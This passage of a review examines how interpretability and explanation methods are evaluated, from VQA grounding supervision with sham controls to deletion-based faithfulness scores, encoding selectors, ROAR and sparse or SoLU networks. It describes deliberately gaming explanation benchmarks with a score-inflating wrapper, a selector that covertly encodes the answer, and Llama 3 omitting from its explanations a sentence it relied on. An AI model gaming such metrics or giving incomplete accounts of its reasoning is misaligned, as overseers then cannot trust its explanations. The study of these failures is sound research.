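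*Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) introduced a related method, SCR. It finds the human-relevant object that most influences the correct answer, and penalizes the model if any irrelevant object influences that answer more. It then penalizes wrong answers that are more sensitive to the relevant object than the correct answer is. SCR reached 49.5 per cent on VQA-CP with the best of several loss weights compared on the test set. The other weights that used both penalties gave 48.7 to 49.4 per cent.

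Wu and Mooney also reported how often the model gave a wrong answer that was more sensitive to the key object than the correct answer was. That share fell from 35.5 to 19.6 per cent of test questions, but the second penalty directly reduces it. It also falls whenever the model makes fewer mistakes. A rough calculation from the accuracies suggests that the rate among wrong answers fell from about 59 to 39 per cent.

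### Training on the wrong regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with deliberately spoiled human scores. In one version they replaced each score s with 1 − s, so the model learned to favour the regions people ignored. In another they gave every region a random score between 0 and 1. In a third they drew new random scores for every pass through the data, so there was no consistent region to learn. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over five runs, with HINT first and SCR second.

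| Regions favoured in training | VQA-CP test | VQA-CP training | VQA v2 validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.1 | 84.0 | 64.4 |
| Relevant | 48.2 / 49.1 | 73.9 / 75.9 | 61.3 / 61.3 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 / 49.2 | 71.2 / 75.7 | 60.3 / 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 / 49.1 | 72.0 / 70.0 | 59.5 / 61.4 |
| Random, redrawn each pass | 48.1 / 49.2 | 71.9 / 69.6 | 59.4 / 61.5 |

On the VQA-CP test, the spoiled versions scored within 0.2 points of the proper ones, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Models trained on relevant regions and models trained on spoiled ones were also both right or both wrong on about 90 per cent of questions.

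Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the gain came from regularization. The extra loss made the models fit the training data less well, so they relied less on its common answers. This helps on VQA-CP, where those answers are misleading, and should hurt where they remain useful. Accuracy fell on the VQA-CP training set and on VQA v2, whose common answers are the same in training and testing. Fine-tuning only on the questions with human data probably caused part of the drop on VQA v2, because accuracy rose slightly when they fine-tuned on the whole training set.

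They confirmed the explanation with a regularizer that uses no information about the image. It adds a second loss that pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. With this loss applied to a fixed 1 per cent of the training data, the model scored 48.9 per cent on VQA-CP, about the same as with HINT or SCR.

Models trained on the regions relevant to people did score better than the other versions on a separate measure of grounding. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as badly grounded if the region that most influenced it was not among the three most relevant to people. Even so, 70 per cent of HINT's correct answers and 80 per cent of SCR's were badly grounded. This measure also relies on gradients, so it isn't fully independent of the training.

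The breakdown by type of question suggests that the human data had some effect on SCR's answers. Most of the gain came from yes/no questions, where "no" is the more common answer in training and "yes" in testing. Accuracy on these rose from 41.1 per cent to 70.3 with relevant regions and 74.7 with random ones. On questions that are neither yes/no nor about numbers, accuracy was 48.0 per cent with relevant regions and 45.1 with random ones, against 47.2 for the original model. These two differences between relevant and random regions nearly cancel, so the totals are equal. For HINT, the difference on the second group of questions was only about half a point.

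### What a sham signal tests

Shrestha and colleagues exposed this problem with a sham signal, which has the same form as the shaping signal but lacks its content. Using a sham keeps the loss, the fine-tuning and their side effects in place, whereas leaving the signal out would remove them. If the result is just as good with the sham, the content was unnecessary for it. A higher score after the real training can't show whether the content was necessary, because it combines the effect of the content with the side effects. Testing on new images could not have exposed the problem either, because HINT had already passed such a test.

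Researchers can also use the control to estimate how much of a grounding score is a side effect. Shrestha and colleagues found that the correlation between importance scores and human scores was 0.011 for the original model, 0.102 after HINT, and 0.057 after HINT trained on random scores redrawn at each pass. About half of the improvement therefore appeared without any information about where people look. For SCR, training on irrelevant regions gave a higher correlation (0.058) than training on relevant ones (0.034).

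A test with a sham signal can also support a method. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a regularizer that gives each training image a fixed random label and discourages the network from memorizing that label. When the researchers reshuffled the labels at every pass, there was nothing to memorize and the regularizer no longer improved test accuracy, so the gain did depend on what the regularizer was designed to measure.

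### The case for better supervision

Any method that weakens a model's habitual answers can do well on VQA-CP, so a failure there doesn't show that explanation supervision fails in general. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) calls the dataset a striking example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. The paper says that almost all the methods evaluated on the dataset were designed specifically for its test set.

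Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) provided the best evidence for the defence in *VisFIS*. Their method trains the model's gradients to match the human marks and to stay small on unmarked objects. It also trains the model to answer correctly when it sees only the marked objects, and to be uncertain when it sees only the unmarked ones. They tested the method on three datasets whose common answers differ between training and testing, and included a control version with random marks. The table gives percentage accuracy.

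| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Answers, with random objects hidden | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| HINT's loss | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| SCR's loss | 37.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| VisFIS, human marks | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random marks | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

VisFIS improved accuracy only with human marks, so the content of the marks mattered. HINT and SCR did not reliably beat training without human marks, which supports the earlier criticism of them. On CLEVR-XAI, the 10.5-point gap between human and random marks overstates the benefit of human marks, because random marks harm the model: they can train it to be uncertain when it sees the relevant object. Compared with the best version without any marks, which is a fairer baseline, the gain is 4.7 points.

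The same experiments give reasons to distrust grounding scores. On CLEVR-XAI, the model's explanations correlated with the human marks at 0.29 for the ordinary model and 0.23 for VisFIS, although VisFIS was more accurate. Ying and colleagues also measured accuracy on images reduced to their relevant objects. Training on human-selected objects raised this accuracy from 48.8 to 76.9 per cent, while training with random objects hidden raised it to 73.6. Hiding random objects therefore achieved nearly 90 per cent of the improvement without human marks, which strengthens the case for a random-masking control in saliency-guided training.

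Poor inputs may also have hidden some of the benefit. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) found that for 70 per cent of the GQA training questions they used, the object detector had missed or misidentified at least one object needed for the answer. They added the missing objects to the training data and tested on questions whose relevant objects the detector had found. When answer frequencies differed between training and testing, HINT raised accuracy from 62.5 to 64.2 per cent and VisFIS raised it to 68.8. Both methods helped less when the human data marked objects by location alone, which often picked out irrelevant neighbours. The quality of the marks therefore appears to matter, although they found no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT.

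### Recent studies

Later results for text are mixed. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) trained language models to attend to words that people had marked as evidence. Averaged over three runs, accuracy improved on 6 to 8 of 14 tasks, depending on the model. That is about as many as would be expected if the training made no difference.

Several image studies have reported gains without testing a sham signal for comparison. *Gaze-VLM* (2025) used eye-tracking data to train a model that predicts events in first-person video. Its score rose from 0.65 to 0.75, compared with 0.67 with only an added attention layer and 0.69 with the gaze drawn onto the training images. These controls rule out some explanations, but gaze from the wrong video might have worked as well. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) rewards a model for accurately locating the objects it reasons about. The reward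 improved average accuracy when the model marked objects with boxes, but not clearly when it used points.

In *GazeRIB*, Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) trained networks to grade lung disease on chest X-rays after blacking out the parts that radiologists had not looked at. With gaze from three or more radiologists, F1 (a score that combines missed cases and false alarms) rose by 5.3 to 7.5 points. They did not test random blackouts. They also trained the whole network on the gaze images but only the final layers of the comparison network, and they acknowledge that they therefore cannot separate the effect of gaze from that of the extra training.

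*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026) did include a sham. Knights trained an image classifier's attention maps to match records of where people looked, and trained a second copy on the same records assigned to the wrong images. The first copy's maps matched human attention better on all five measures, so the improvement depended on pairing each image with its own record. But the same kind of attention map was used for both training and grading. A sham can't remove that overlap, so the result shows only that the network learned what the loss function trained it to do.

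Knights responds to this circularity by arguing that the network also acquired human preferences that the loss did not explicitly include. The original classifier gave slightly more attention to large objects than to small ones, while people and the trained classifier did the reverse. This is weak evidence, because a model that copies where people look will also copy their preference for small objects. The sham copy also moved about 40 per cent of the way from the original classifier's preference to the trained one's. Records from the wrong images still contain general habits, such as looking at the centre, which may explain part of this shift.

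Accuracy stayed almost the same, which Knights presents as evidence that attention can be made human-like without hurting performance. However, his loss also penalized any change in the network's final summary of the image, which it uses to choose a class. The training therefore changed the maps but kept the basis for the answers nearly the same. Covering the regions that gained attention, and comparing how much the original and trained classifiers' answers change, would show whether the answers had come to depend more on those regions.

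## Scoring explanations by deleting words

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both depend on how confident a model is when given incomplete text. If the highlights make up a tenth of a film review, the sufficiency test gives the model only those disconnected words, and the comprehensiveness test gives it the review with gaps where they were. If a classifier was trained only on complete reviews, its confidence may fall because the evidence is gone or because the text is unlike its training data, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

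Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) show in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* how badly a model can handle texts with masked words. The initial training of language models such as RoBERTa usually masks only 12 or 15 per cent of each text, but a deletion test can mask any share of it, including the whole text. After ordinary fine-tuning, RoBERTa did worse on fully masked texts than it would have done by always choosing the most common class, a baseline that a model should at least match when it has no words to go on.

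### A wrapper that raises the score

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited this gap on purpose. They took a trained classifier and a saliency method and changed neither. Around the classifier they built a wrapper containing a second network, which detects whether an input is a full text, only the highlighted words, or a text without them. For incomplete inputs, it also detects which label the highlights belonged to. The wrapper then follows three rules:

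- For a full text, return the original classifier's answer.
- For the highlighted words of label y, report 100 per cent confidence in y.
- For a text without the highlighted words of label y, report zero confidence in y.

In one example, a classifier is 70 per cent confident that the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive. Deleting the highlighted words lowers its confidence to 40 per cent, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The wrapper detects the missing words and reports zero confidence instead, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the highest possible score for a prediction with 70 per cent confidence. When given only the highlighted words, it reports 100 per cent confidence, so sufficiency is 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3, also the best possible score. The prediction and highlighted words for the full review stay the same.

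The table gives the results on Movies, the film reviews from ERASER, with the top 10 per cent of words highlighted. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, but the table uses the usual sign, so lower sufficiency scores are better.

| Highlights chosen by | Comprehensiveness, original → wrapped | Sufficiency, original → wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.11 → 0.09 |
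| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.08 → 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.01 → 0.00 |
| Random choice | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.06 → −0.12 |

The classifier's F1 score was 92.4 throughout. With the wrapper, random highlights scored much higher on comprehensiveness than any real saliency method did without it. Sufficiency changed less because it had less room to improve: the original classifier was already 85.8 per cent confident on average when it saw only the highlighted words. The detector also made mistakes, with an accuracy between 85 and 94 per cent on this dataset.

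Some rows in the paper's tables are identical for different datasets. For example, the rows for random highlights are the same for Movies and BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, so at least one is probably a copying error. The conclusion doesn't depend on these rows, because on MultiRC, whose row for random highlights is not a duplicate, comprehensiveness rose from 0.10 to 0.75 while the F1 score stayed at 71.4.

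Nobody would build this wrapper by accident, because it needs a new detector for every pairing of classifier and saliency method. The experiment is also not evidence that published scores are inflated this way. Hsia and colleagues reply that people are supposed to optimize a benchmark. Lowering the error rate on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, required real advances in computer vision, but researchers can raise these two scores without any advance in explanation.

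Their reply matters most when the score is part of the training loss, as in some versions of UNIREX. Such a loss rewards low confidence on texts with the highlights removed, even if the network achieves it by reacting to the gaps. Training doesn't necessarily teach the network to do this. When Chan and colleagues trained a classifier on both scores with random highlights, its sufficiency stayed poor. But scoring random highlights as a control might not reveal the problem, because a network that learned to detect the gaps left by one method's highlights might treat random gaps as ordinary text.

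### Selectors that signal the answer

Some systems are designed to guarantee that the explanation is sufficient for the prediction. One network, the selector, receives the whole input and picks a few words or pixels. A second network, the predictor, receives only those and predicts the label. The two are trained together to make the predictions accurate. If the predictions are accurate, it seems the selected features must contain the evidence for the label.

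*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) found that a predictor can be accurate even when the features selected as its explanation contain too little evidence for the answer. The paper tested L2X, which trains a selector to choose the parts of an input that a predictor sees. On images of handwritten digits, the selector revealed only one pixel out of 784, yet the predictor identified the digit 96.0 per cent of the time. One pixel's value is not enough to identify a digit that reliably. The selector had classified the image itself and signalled the answer through its choice of pixel, using a code the predictor had learned. For example, it could reveal the first pixel for a zero and the second for a one.

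Better training would not remove the code, because encoding the answer is optimal under the training objective. Jethani and colleagues proved that the best solution reveals at most one feature when the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalizes each revealed feature.

To detect this, they proposed EVAL-X, a separate network that grades the selections. It trains on inputs in which each feature independently has a 50% chance of being hidden. The pattern of hidden features then carries no information about the label, so EVAL-X never learns a code and has to rely on the visible values. The table gives percentage accuracy on the digits. A network given every pixel scored 97.8.

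| System | Its own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

L2X fell almost to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Jethani and colleagues proposed REAL-X as an alternative. Its selector is trained against a predictor that, like EVAL-X, was trained on randomly masked inputs. REAL-X's score of 86.7 is therefore partly circular, because one network of this kind was used to train its pixel selection and another was used to score it.

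Other evidence for REAL-X is more independent. In three synthetic datasets, one variable determined which of the others affected the label. REAL-X selected that variable every time, while the three jointly trained systems selected it between 24 and 62 per cent of the time. Two radiologists also ranked the four systems' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they contained enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, and the next best system's was 2.29. The radiologists judged whether the selected regions would be enough for a doctor, not whether the network used them.

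### How a separately trained grader can still be wrong

EVAL-X shares no weights with the system it grades, and random masking stops it from learning that system's code. Hsia and colleagues nevertheless got good scores from it with explanations that had almost nothing to do with the classifier. They counted how often each word occurred in positive and in negative training reviews, then highlighted the words in each test review that were most typical of the classifier's predicted label. EVAL-X's accuracy was 83.7 per cent with ten highlighted words and 92.4 per cent with 100, compared with 92.5 per cent for the classifier on full reviews. Jethani and colleagues treat a sharp drop in accuracy as the sign of encoding. Hsia and colleagues took a sharp drop to mean 10 per cent, and neither result fell that far.

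If they could query EVAL-X itself, they only had to find one word in the review that made it output the label they wanted.

Explanations can score well on EVAL-X this way because it estimates how well the selected words predict the label in the dataset, without taking the classifier into account. A classifier might base its decision on the length of a review, and highlights such as "superb" and "moving" would still score well. Training the grader separately removes errors that it would otherwise share with the system, but the grader can still measure the wrong thing. The word-counting scheme is a milder failure than the one-pixel code, though, because words typical of negative reviews are usually evidence of a negative review, and most classifiers probably use them.

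Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, worked out more exactly what EVAL-X can detect. They call an explanation encoding if knowing which features it selected helps to predict the label beyond what the values of those features reveal. In one of their examples, there are three fair coins, *a*, *b* and *c*. The label matches *a* 90 per cent of the time when *c* is heads, and *b* 90 per cent of the time when *c* is tails. An explanation that shows *a* when *c* is heads and *b* when *c* is tails is encoding, because the choice of coin depends on *c*, which the explanation doesn't show.

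Suppose that EVAL-X has learned the probabilities perfectly. When it sees only a, it doesn't know whether a is the coin that matters, so it gives the label a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 of matching. The label actually matches 90 per cent of the time, because the explanation shows a only when a matters. The average log-likelihood, the score that Puli and colleagues analyse, is then 0.9 × ln 0.7 + 0.1 × ln 0.3 ≈ −0.44. The same calculation for other explanations gives:

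| The explanation shows | Log-likelihood (higher is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| c and the coin that matters | −0.33 | 90% |
| Only the coin that matters (encoding) | −0.44 | 90% |
| Always a | −0.61 | 70% |
| Always c | −0.69 | 50% |

The explanation that shows everything relevant has the best log-likelihood. Puli and colleagues prove more generally that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score is never encoding. But if the explanation may show only one coin, the encoding explanation scores best. If the score is accuracy, which Hsia and colleagues used along with a related measure, hiding c does not lower it. This helps explain how their scheme could score so well without contradicting the theorem, which also assumes a perfectly trained grader.

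REAL-X had the same problem when Puli and colleagues restricted it to one feature. In a task with images of cats and dogs, the colour of one part of each image determined which of two animal pictures set the label. For every image, REAL-X showed only the relevant animal and left out the colour.

Puli and colleagues' remedy, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score in proportion to how much the choice of features reveals about the label beyond what their values reveal. With a large enough penalty, every encoding explanation ranks below every non-encoding one. In practice, trained networks have to estimate the penalty, and an estimation error can give a non-encoding explanation too low a score. The paper suggests that researchers could also optimize explanations for STRIPE-X, though a different method would then be needed to grade them.

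One experiment used STRIPE-X to test explanations by Llama 3, a language model. Each review described a day with one adjective and a film with another, then either ended or told the reader in a second sentence to swap the adjectives. The model had to judge the film and select every word it had relied on. On more than 70 per cent of the reviews, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but omitted the second sentence, even though its choice of adjective changed with that sentence. The explanations scored −2.78, while an honest explanation can't score below −0.69, the score for pure guessing. The changes in the model's selections also show that it relied on the sentence it omitted, so this finding doesn't depend on STRIPE-X alone.

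### Removing features and retraining

Another response to unfamiliar inputs is to train a new network on them. Hooker and colleagues proposed the standard version, ROAR (remove and retrain), in 2019, and Cai, Ardoin and colleagues re-examined it in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2025). The researcher makes a saliency map for every training and test image, blanks out the highest-scoring pixels, trains a new network on the damaged images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on damaged images, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information, and a larger fall counts as a better score for the map.

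Hooker and colleagues found that many popular saliency methods did no better than random maps. Cai and colleagues similarly found that, with 90 per cent of the pixels removed, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random removal on three image datasets.

The new network can learn from evidence that the original one ignored, so these results don't show that the maps were wrong about the original network. Suppose a classifier relies on "terrible" and ignores "awful" in reviews that contain both. A map that highlights only "terrible" describes that classifier correctly. But a new classifier trained without "terrible" will learn to use "awful" and remain accurate, so the map will fail the test even though it was correct.

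Cai and colleagues identify features with negative scores as another source of distortion in ROAR. Wheels, for example, might be stronger evidence for "truck" than for "car", so they would get a negative score in a picture of a car. Because ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, it would take the wheels off the trucks but leave them on the cars. The new network could then use wheels to identify cars more easily than the old one did. In one of their examples, which used Integrated Gradients, removing pixels by the absolute value of their scores brought accuracy to 6 per cent below its level under random removal.

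A saliency map depends on what is in the image, so the shape of the deleted region may also reveal the label. Jethani and colleagues point out that a retrained network can learn to use that shape. ROAR also fails to detect encoding. In the coin example, removing the coin that matters leaves nothing that predicts the label, so the explanation that hides c gets a perfect score.

Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-scoring pixels, remove the rest, and retrain only the final classification layer, leaving the other layers as they were in the network being explained. This version needs a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, so it is about 100 times faster. But keeping the selected pixels favours explanations that encode the answer, because high accuracy now counts as success. A one-pixel code like L2X's could score well if the retrained layer learned to decode it. Freezing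 the other layers makes this harder but still possible.

The researchers defend the new test partly by its results. On the three small datasets, it ranked Integrated Gradients first, as the theory behind that method would predict. But a test chosen because it gives the expected ranking can't also be independent evidence for that ranking. The test did produce one result they hadn't expected, which was that Integrated Gradients did no better than random on a transformer trained on ImageNet. One explanation they offer is that opposing effects can cancel. For example, with the function (x₁ − x₂)² and a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives both inputs a score of zero at (1, 1), although changing either one alone would change the output.

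### Training a model to expect missing words

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar avoid both the unfamiliar inputs and the substitute network by changing how they train the original model. In their masked fine-tuning, they leave half of the texts in each training batch complete and mask a random share of the words, from none to all, in each of the others. They then use the same model for both the predictions and the deletion test.

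They tried this with RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets and found no loss of performance on complete texts. Training took longer, sometimes about twice as many passes through the data, and some runs on synthetic reasoning tasks failed to converge. On fully masked texts, the models now did about as well as guessing the most common class. A statistical test that compares a model's internal activations with those on familiar texts consistently flagged masked inputs as unusual for ordinarily fine-tuned models, but not for these. The researchers acknowledge that such a test can detect unfamiliar inputs but can't prove that inputs are familiar.

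Masked fine-tuning also discourages the behaviour that Hsia and colleagues built into their wrapper. A model that assigned zero confidence to the right label whenever it detected gaps would make large errors on the masked half of its training data. Someone could still build a wrapper that behaved normally on random gaps and abnormally on those left by one saliency method, but the training doesn't reward this behaviour.

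The researchers graded nine kinds of explanation using a model that can handle masked text. For each kind, they masked the tenth of the words rated most important, recalculated the importance of the rest, masked another tenth, and continued until every word was masked. The score is the area between the resulting accuracy curve and the curve for masking words in random order, as a percentage, and higher scores are better.

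| Explanation | SST2 (film reviews) | bAbI-2 (synthetic reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Signed explanations distinguish words that support the prediction from words that count against it. Leave-one-out masks each word in turn and records the effect on the prediction. Beam search tries many masking orders and keeps those that damage the prediction most, so it optimizes the same score used to evaluate it.

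The direct optimization improved on leave-one-out's score by 4.8 points on SST2 and by less than one point on bAbI-2. Leave-one-out uses the same masking operation as the score, which could favour it over gradient methods, and it scored far higher than they did on SST2. But Integrated Gradients, which doesn't mask anything, did equally well on bAbI-2, so the shared operation can't be a large advantage everywhere.

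There is a good case for optimizing the score. If the question is what happens when words are deleted, and the model has learned to handle missing words, the deletion order that most harms its predictions is the best answer. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar conclude that their model is indirectly explainable by design, because researchers can search for explanations with high measured faithfulness.

But the search also finds orders that push the model into mistakes. In a relative version of the score, 100 per cent stands for an explanation that immediately lowers accuracy to its level on fully masked text. Beam search reached 187 per cent on SST2. The score can exceed 100 per cent because masking only the words that support the right label leaves those that support the wrong one. In a positive review that praises a film but calls its opening slow, masking the praise may make the model predict "negative".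 The order correctly identifies the words that supported the prediction, but its score also depends on how easily the remaining words mislead the model.

For each text, the search also compares many orders for deleting words and picks the best one based on how the model responds to particular gaps. Some of those responses may be quirks. Testing on new texts doesn't correct for this, because the search starts again on each one. A better check would be to replace the top-ranked words with plausible alternatives, instead of deleting them, and see whether the ranking still predicts which replacements change the answer.

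The paper also claims, on weaker evidence, that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful. The researchers' test isn't valid for ordinary models, so they couldn't use it to compare those models with their own. Instead, they compared their results with those from an improved version of ROAR. On SST2, the gradient's relative score was 26.1 per cent with the improved ROAR and 40.4 per cent with their own method. They call this comparison imperfect because the two tests were run on different models.

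### Deletion scores for large language models

Madsen and colleagues, who extended random masking to pretraining in Steerling-8B, consider an explanation faithful only if it predicts the effect of an intervention and the model has trained on interventions of that kind. Researchers continue to use deletion scores for most large language models, but the scores are not valid measures of faithfulness by this standard because these models learn to predict the next word from text without gaps.

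Researchers also delete words in different ways. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* removes one to five words from short texts and 1 to 5 per cent of long ones. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) removes 10 to 50 per cent. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which compares scores for six models on seven prompts, warns that masking words can give different results from replacing them.

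Some explanation methods also resemble the tests used to grade them. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* studies whether removing attention layers from a model makes its explanations less faithful. It uses LIME and a version of SHAP, partly because they tend to do well on faithfulness tests. Both methods hide parts of the input, as do the faithfulness scores. Using the same methods before and after the removal makes the comparison fairer, but a model with fewer layers may also respond differently to missing words, which would change the scores even if the explanations were equally accurate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a more complete overlap. One faithfulness test checks whether an explanation's scores add up to the change in output from a baseline. Integrated Gradients scores always do, so the method passes this test regardless of the model's behavior.

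Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in newer "soft" deletion scores, which delete words at random instead of deleting a fixed set. The sufficiency test keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score, and the comprehensiveness test removes each word with that probability. An explanation that gave every word a score of 0.9 would do well on both tests, even though it wouldn't show which words matter. The sufficiency test would keep about 90 per cent of the words and hardly change the output, while the comprehensiveness test would remove about 90 per cent and change it a lot.

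The correction raises all of an explanation's scores to a power chosen to give a fixed average, so that every explanation removes the same expected amount of text. Suppose four words have scores of 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.30. To keep half the words on average, the test takes square roots, giving 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The ranking stays the same. An explanation that scores every word 0.9 now scores every word 0.5, which is no better than tossing a coin for each word.

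The corrected test still uses unfamiliar inputs. It removes a word by setting the numbers that represent it to zero, and the models in the study, Llama and Mistral, don't normally receive such inputs in training. Huang and Chan also introduce their own explanation method, which does well on the corrected comprehensiveness score, while no method clearly leads on corrected sufficiency. Their method combines gradients with attention and doesn't optimize either score, so it overlaps with the scores much less than beam search does. A good result on a score that other researchers designed would still be stronger evidence.

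Deleting text may also fail to remove the information from a large language model. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tests whether a model can still produce a statement without the source sentences that an explanation selected. A separate network judges whether the new text implies the original statement. The models could often write something plausible from memory, which limited what the deletion could show. A correct explanation can then score poorly because the model has a second source for the same fact.

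Researchers can check a score before relying on it by applying it to models that they have reason to expect will rank in a certain order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) did this for measures of chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Every measure clearly separated two models, but a measure that blocks parts of the model's attention reversed the predicted order. Measures based on gradients gave the predicted order, and the researchers used those as their main measures. Two models are a small test, and the prediction could be wrong. But if the prediction was right, training on the measure that reversed the order would have favoured less faithful reasoning, and grading with the same measure would have recorded the change as an improvement.

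## Networks built to be readable and the circuits found in them

Saliency maps and deletion scores relate a model's output to its input. Working out what a model's internal parts do is harder, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as cats' heads, the fronts of cars and paws. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Some researchers have therefore changed how they build or train networks so that each part does fewer things. The measure they then use to check whether the parts have become easier to understand can overlap with the change they made.

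### Softmax linear units

At Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output. An ordinary activation function handles each neuron separately. Theirs, called SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of inputs to the layer's neurons. Softmax converts the list into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest inputs getting most of the total. The inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), so strong neurons suppress weak ones. A concept concentrated in one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, but one spread evenly over four, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Training therefore favours giving a concept its own neuron.

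On its own, SoLU made a model perform like an ordinary model 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Elhage and colleagues corrected this by adding layer normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size, after the activation function. The resulting models performed about as well as ordinary models of the same size.

Some of the researchers rated 660 neurons without knowing which model each came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly, and called it interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. In models of 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35 to 60 per cent. In the largest model, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the share was 42 per cent with SoLU and 33 per cent without. They rated only 60 neurons per model,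 so this nine-point gap is about one standard error and could easily be chance.

They also rated a 16-layer model that had the extra normalization but an ordinary activation function. Its share was about halfway between those of the other two, so SoLU may account for only part of the improvement.

### Concepts hidden in small activations

Blinding stopped the raters from favouring their own model, but they judged each neuron by its strongest activations, which SoLU is designed to make cleaner. Layer normalization partly undoes SoLU's effect on weaker activations. If SoLU shrinks all of a layer's outputs, normalization enlarges them again, so a concept spread across many neurons can persist as a pattern of small activations and still influence the model's answer. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this was partly why performance recovered, and that SoLU made some concepts easier to see while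 hiding others.

One of them tested this on a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". He sorted about a thousand passages by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, many more were unrelated to the two words after normalization than before. The check was informal, unblinded and limited to one neuron, but it covered activations that the main rating had left out.

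The normalization also creates a problem for the comparison. Softmax divides every neuron's value by the same total, and normalization cancels any factor that the whole layer shares. A network that used x × exp(x) instead would therefore give exactly the same answers. But its activations before normalization, which the raters saw, would be different, and the passages that activated each neuron most might be different too. The rating could change even though the network's behaviour had not. Rating one trained network in both forms would show how large this effect is.

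In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues say they have become more pessimistic about the rating. A neuron that responds to one thing when strongly active may respond to many things when less active. They found that strong activations were a poor guide to weaker ones, "at least once one begins trying to optimize" the strong ones. New passages or new raters would not have helped, because the raters needed to see the whole range of activations.

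Some of the evidence for SoLU doesn't depend on the rating. In a one-layer model, researchers can directly calculate how each neuron changes the probability of every next token. One neuron was most active on base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. Its weights raised the probability of tokens that randomly mix uppercase and lowercase letters, as expected if the neuron responds to base64. This is a single chosen example, but the weights could have turned out not to fit the interpretation.

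### Holding most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while limiting the connections between neurons. After each update, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, keeping fewer weights as the first half of training progressed. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few input and output connections.

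The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find a task's circuit, they trained an on/off switch for every node, meaning a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the model's shared internal state. Switching a node off fixed its activation at its average over the training data. They trained the switches to minimize the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept, then counted the circuit's edges, the nonzero weights connecting the remaining nodes. At the same task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model of similar overall performance.

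This comparison partly measures what the training imposed, because the training limits nonzero weights and the score counts them. Suppose ten nodes send signals to ten others. A dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model in which each node keeps one connection has ten, though both circuits contain 20 nodes. Training did not guarantee this result, since a sparse model might have needed far more nodes for the same task. But a circuit with a sixteenth of the edges is not necessarily 16 times easier to understand, and Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability".

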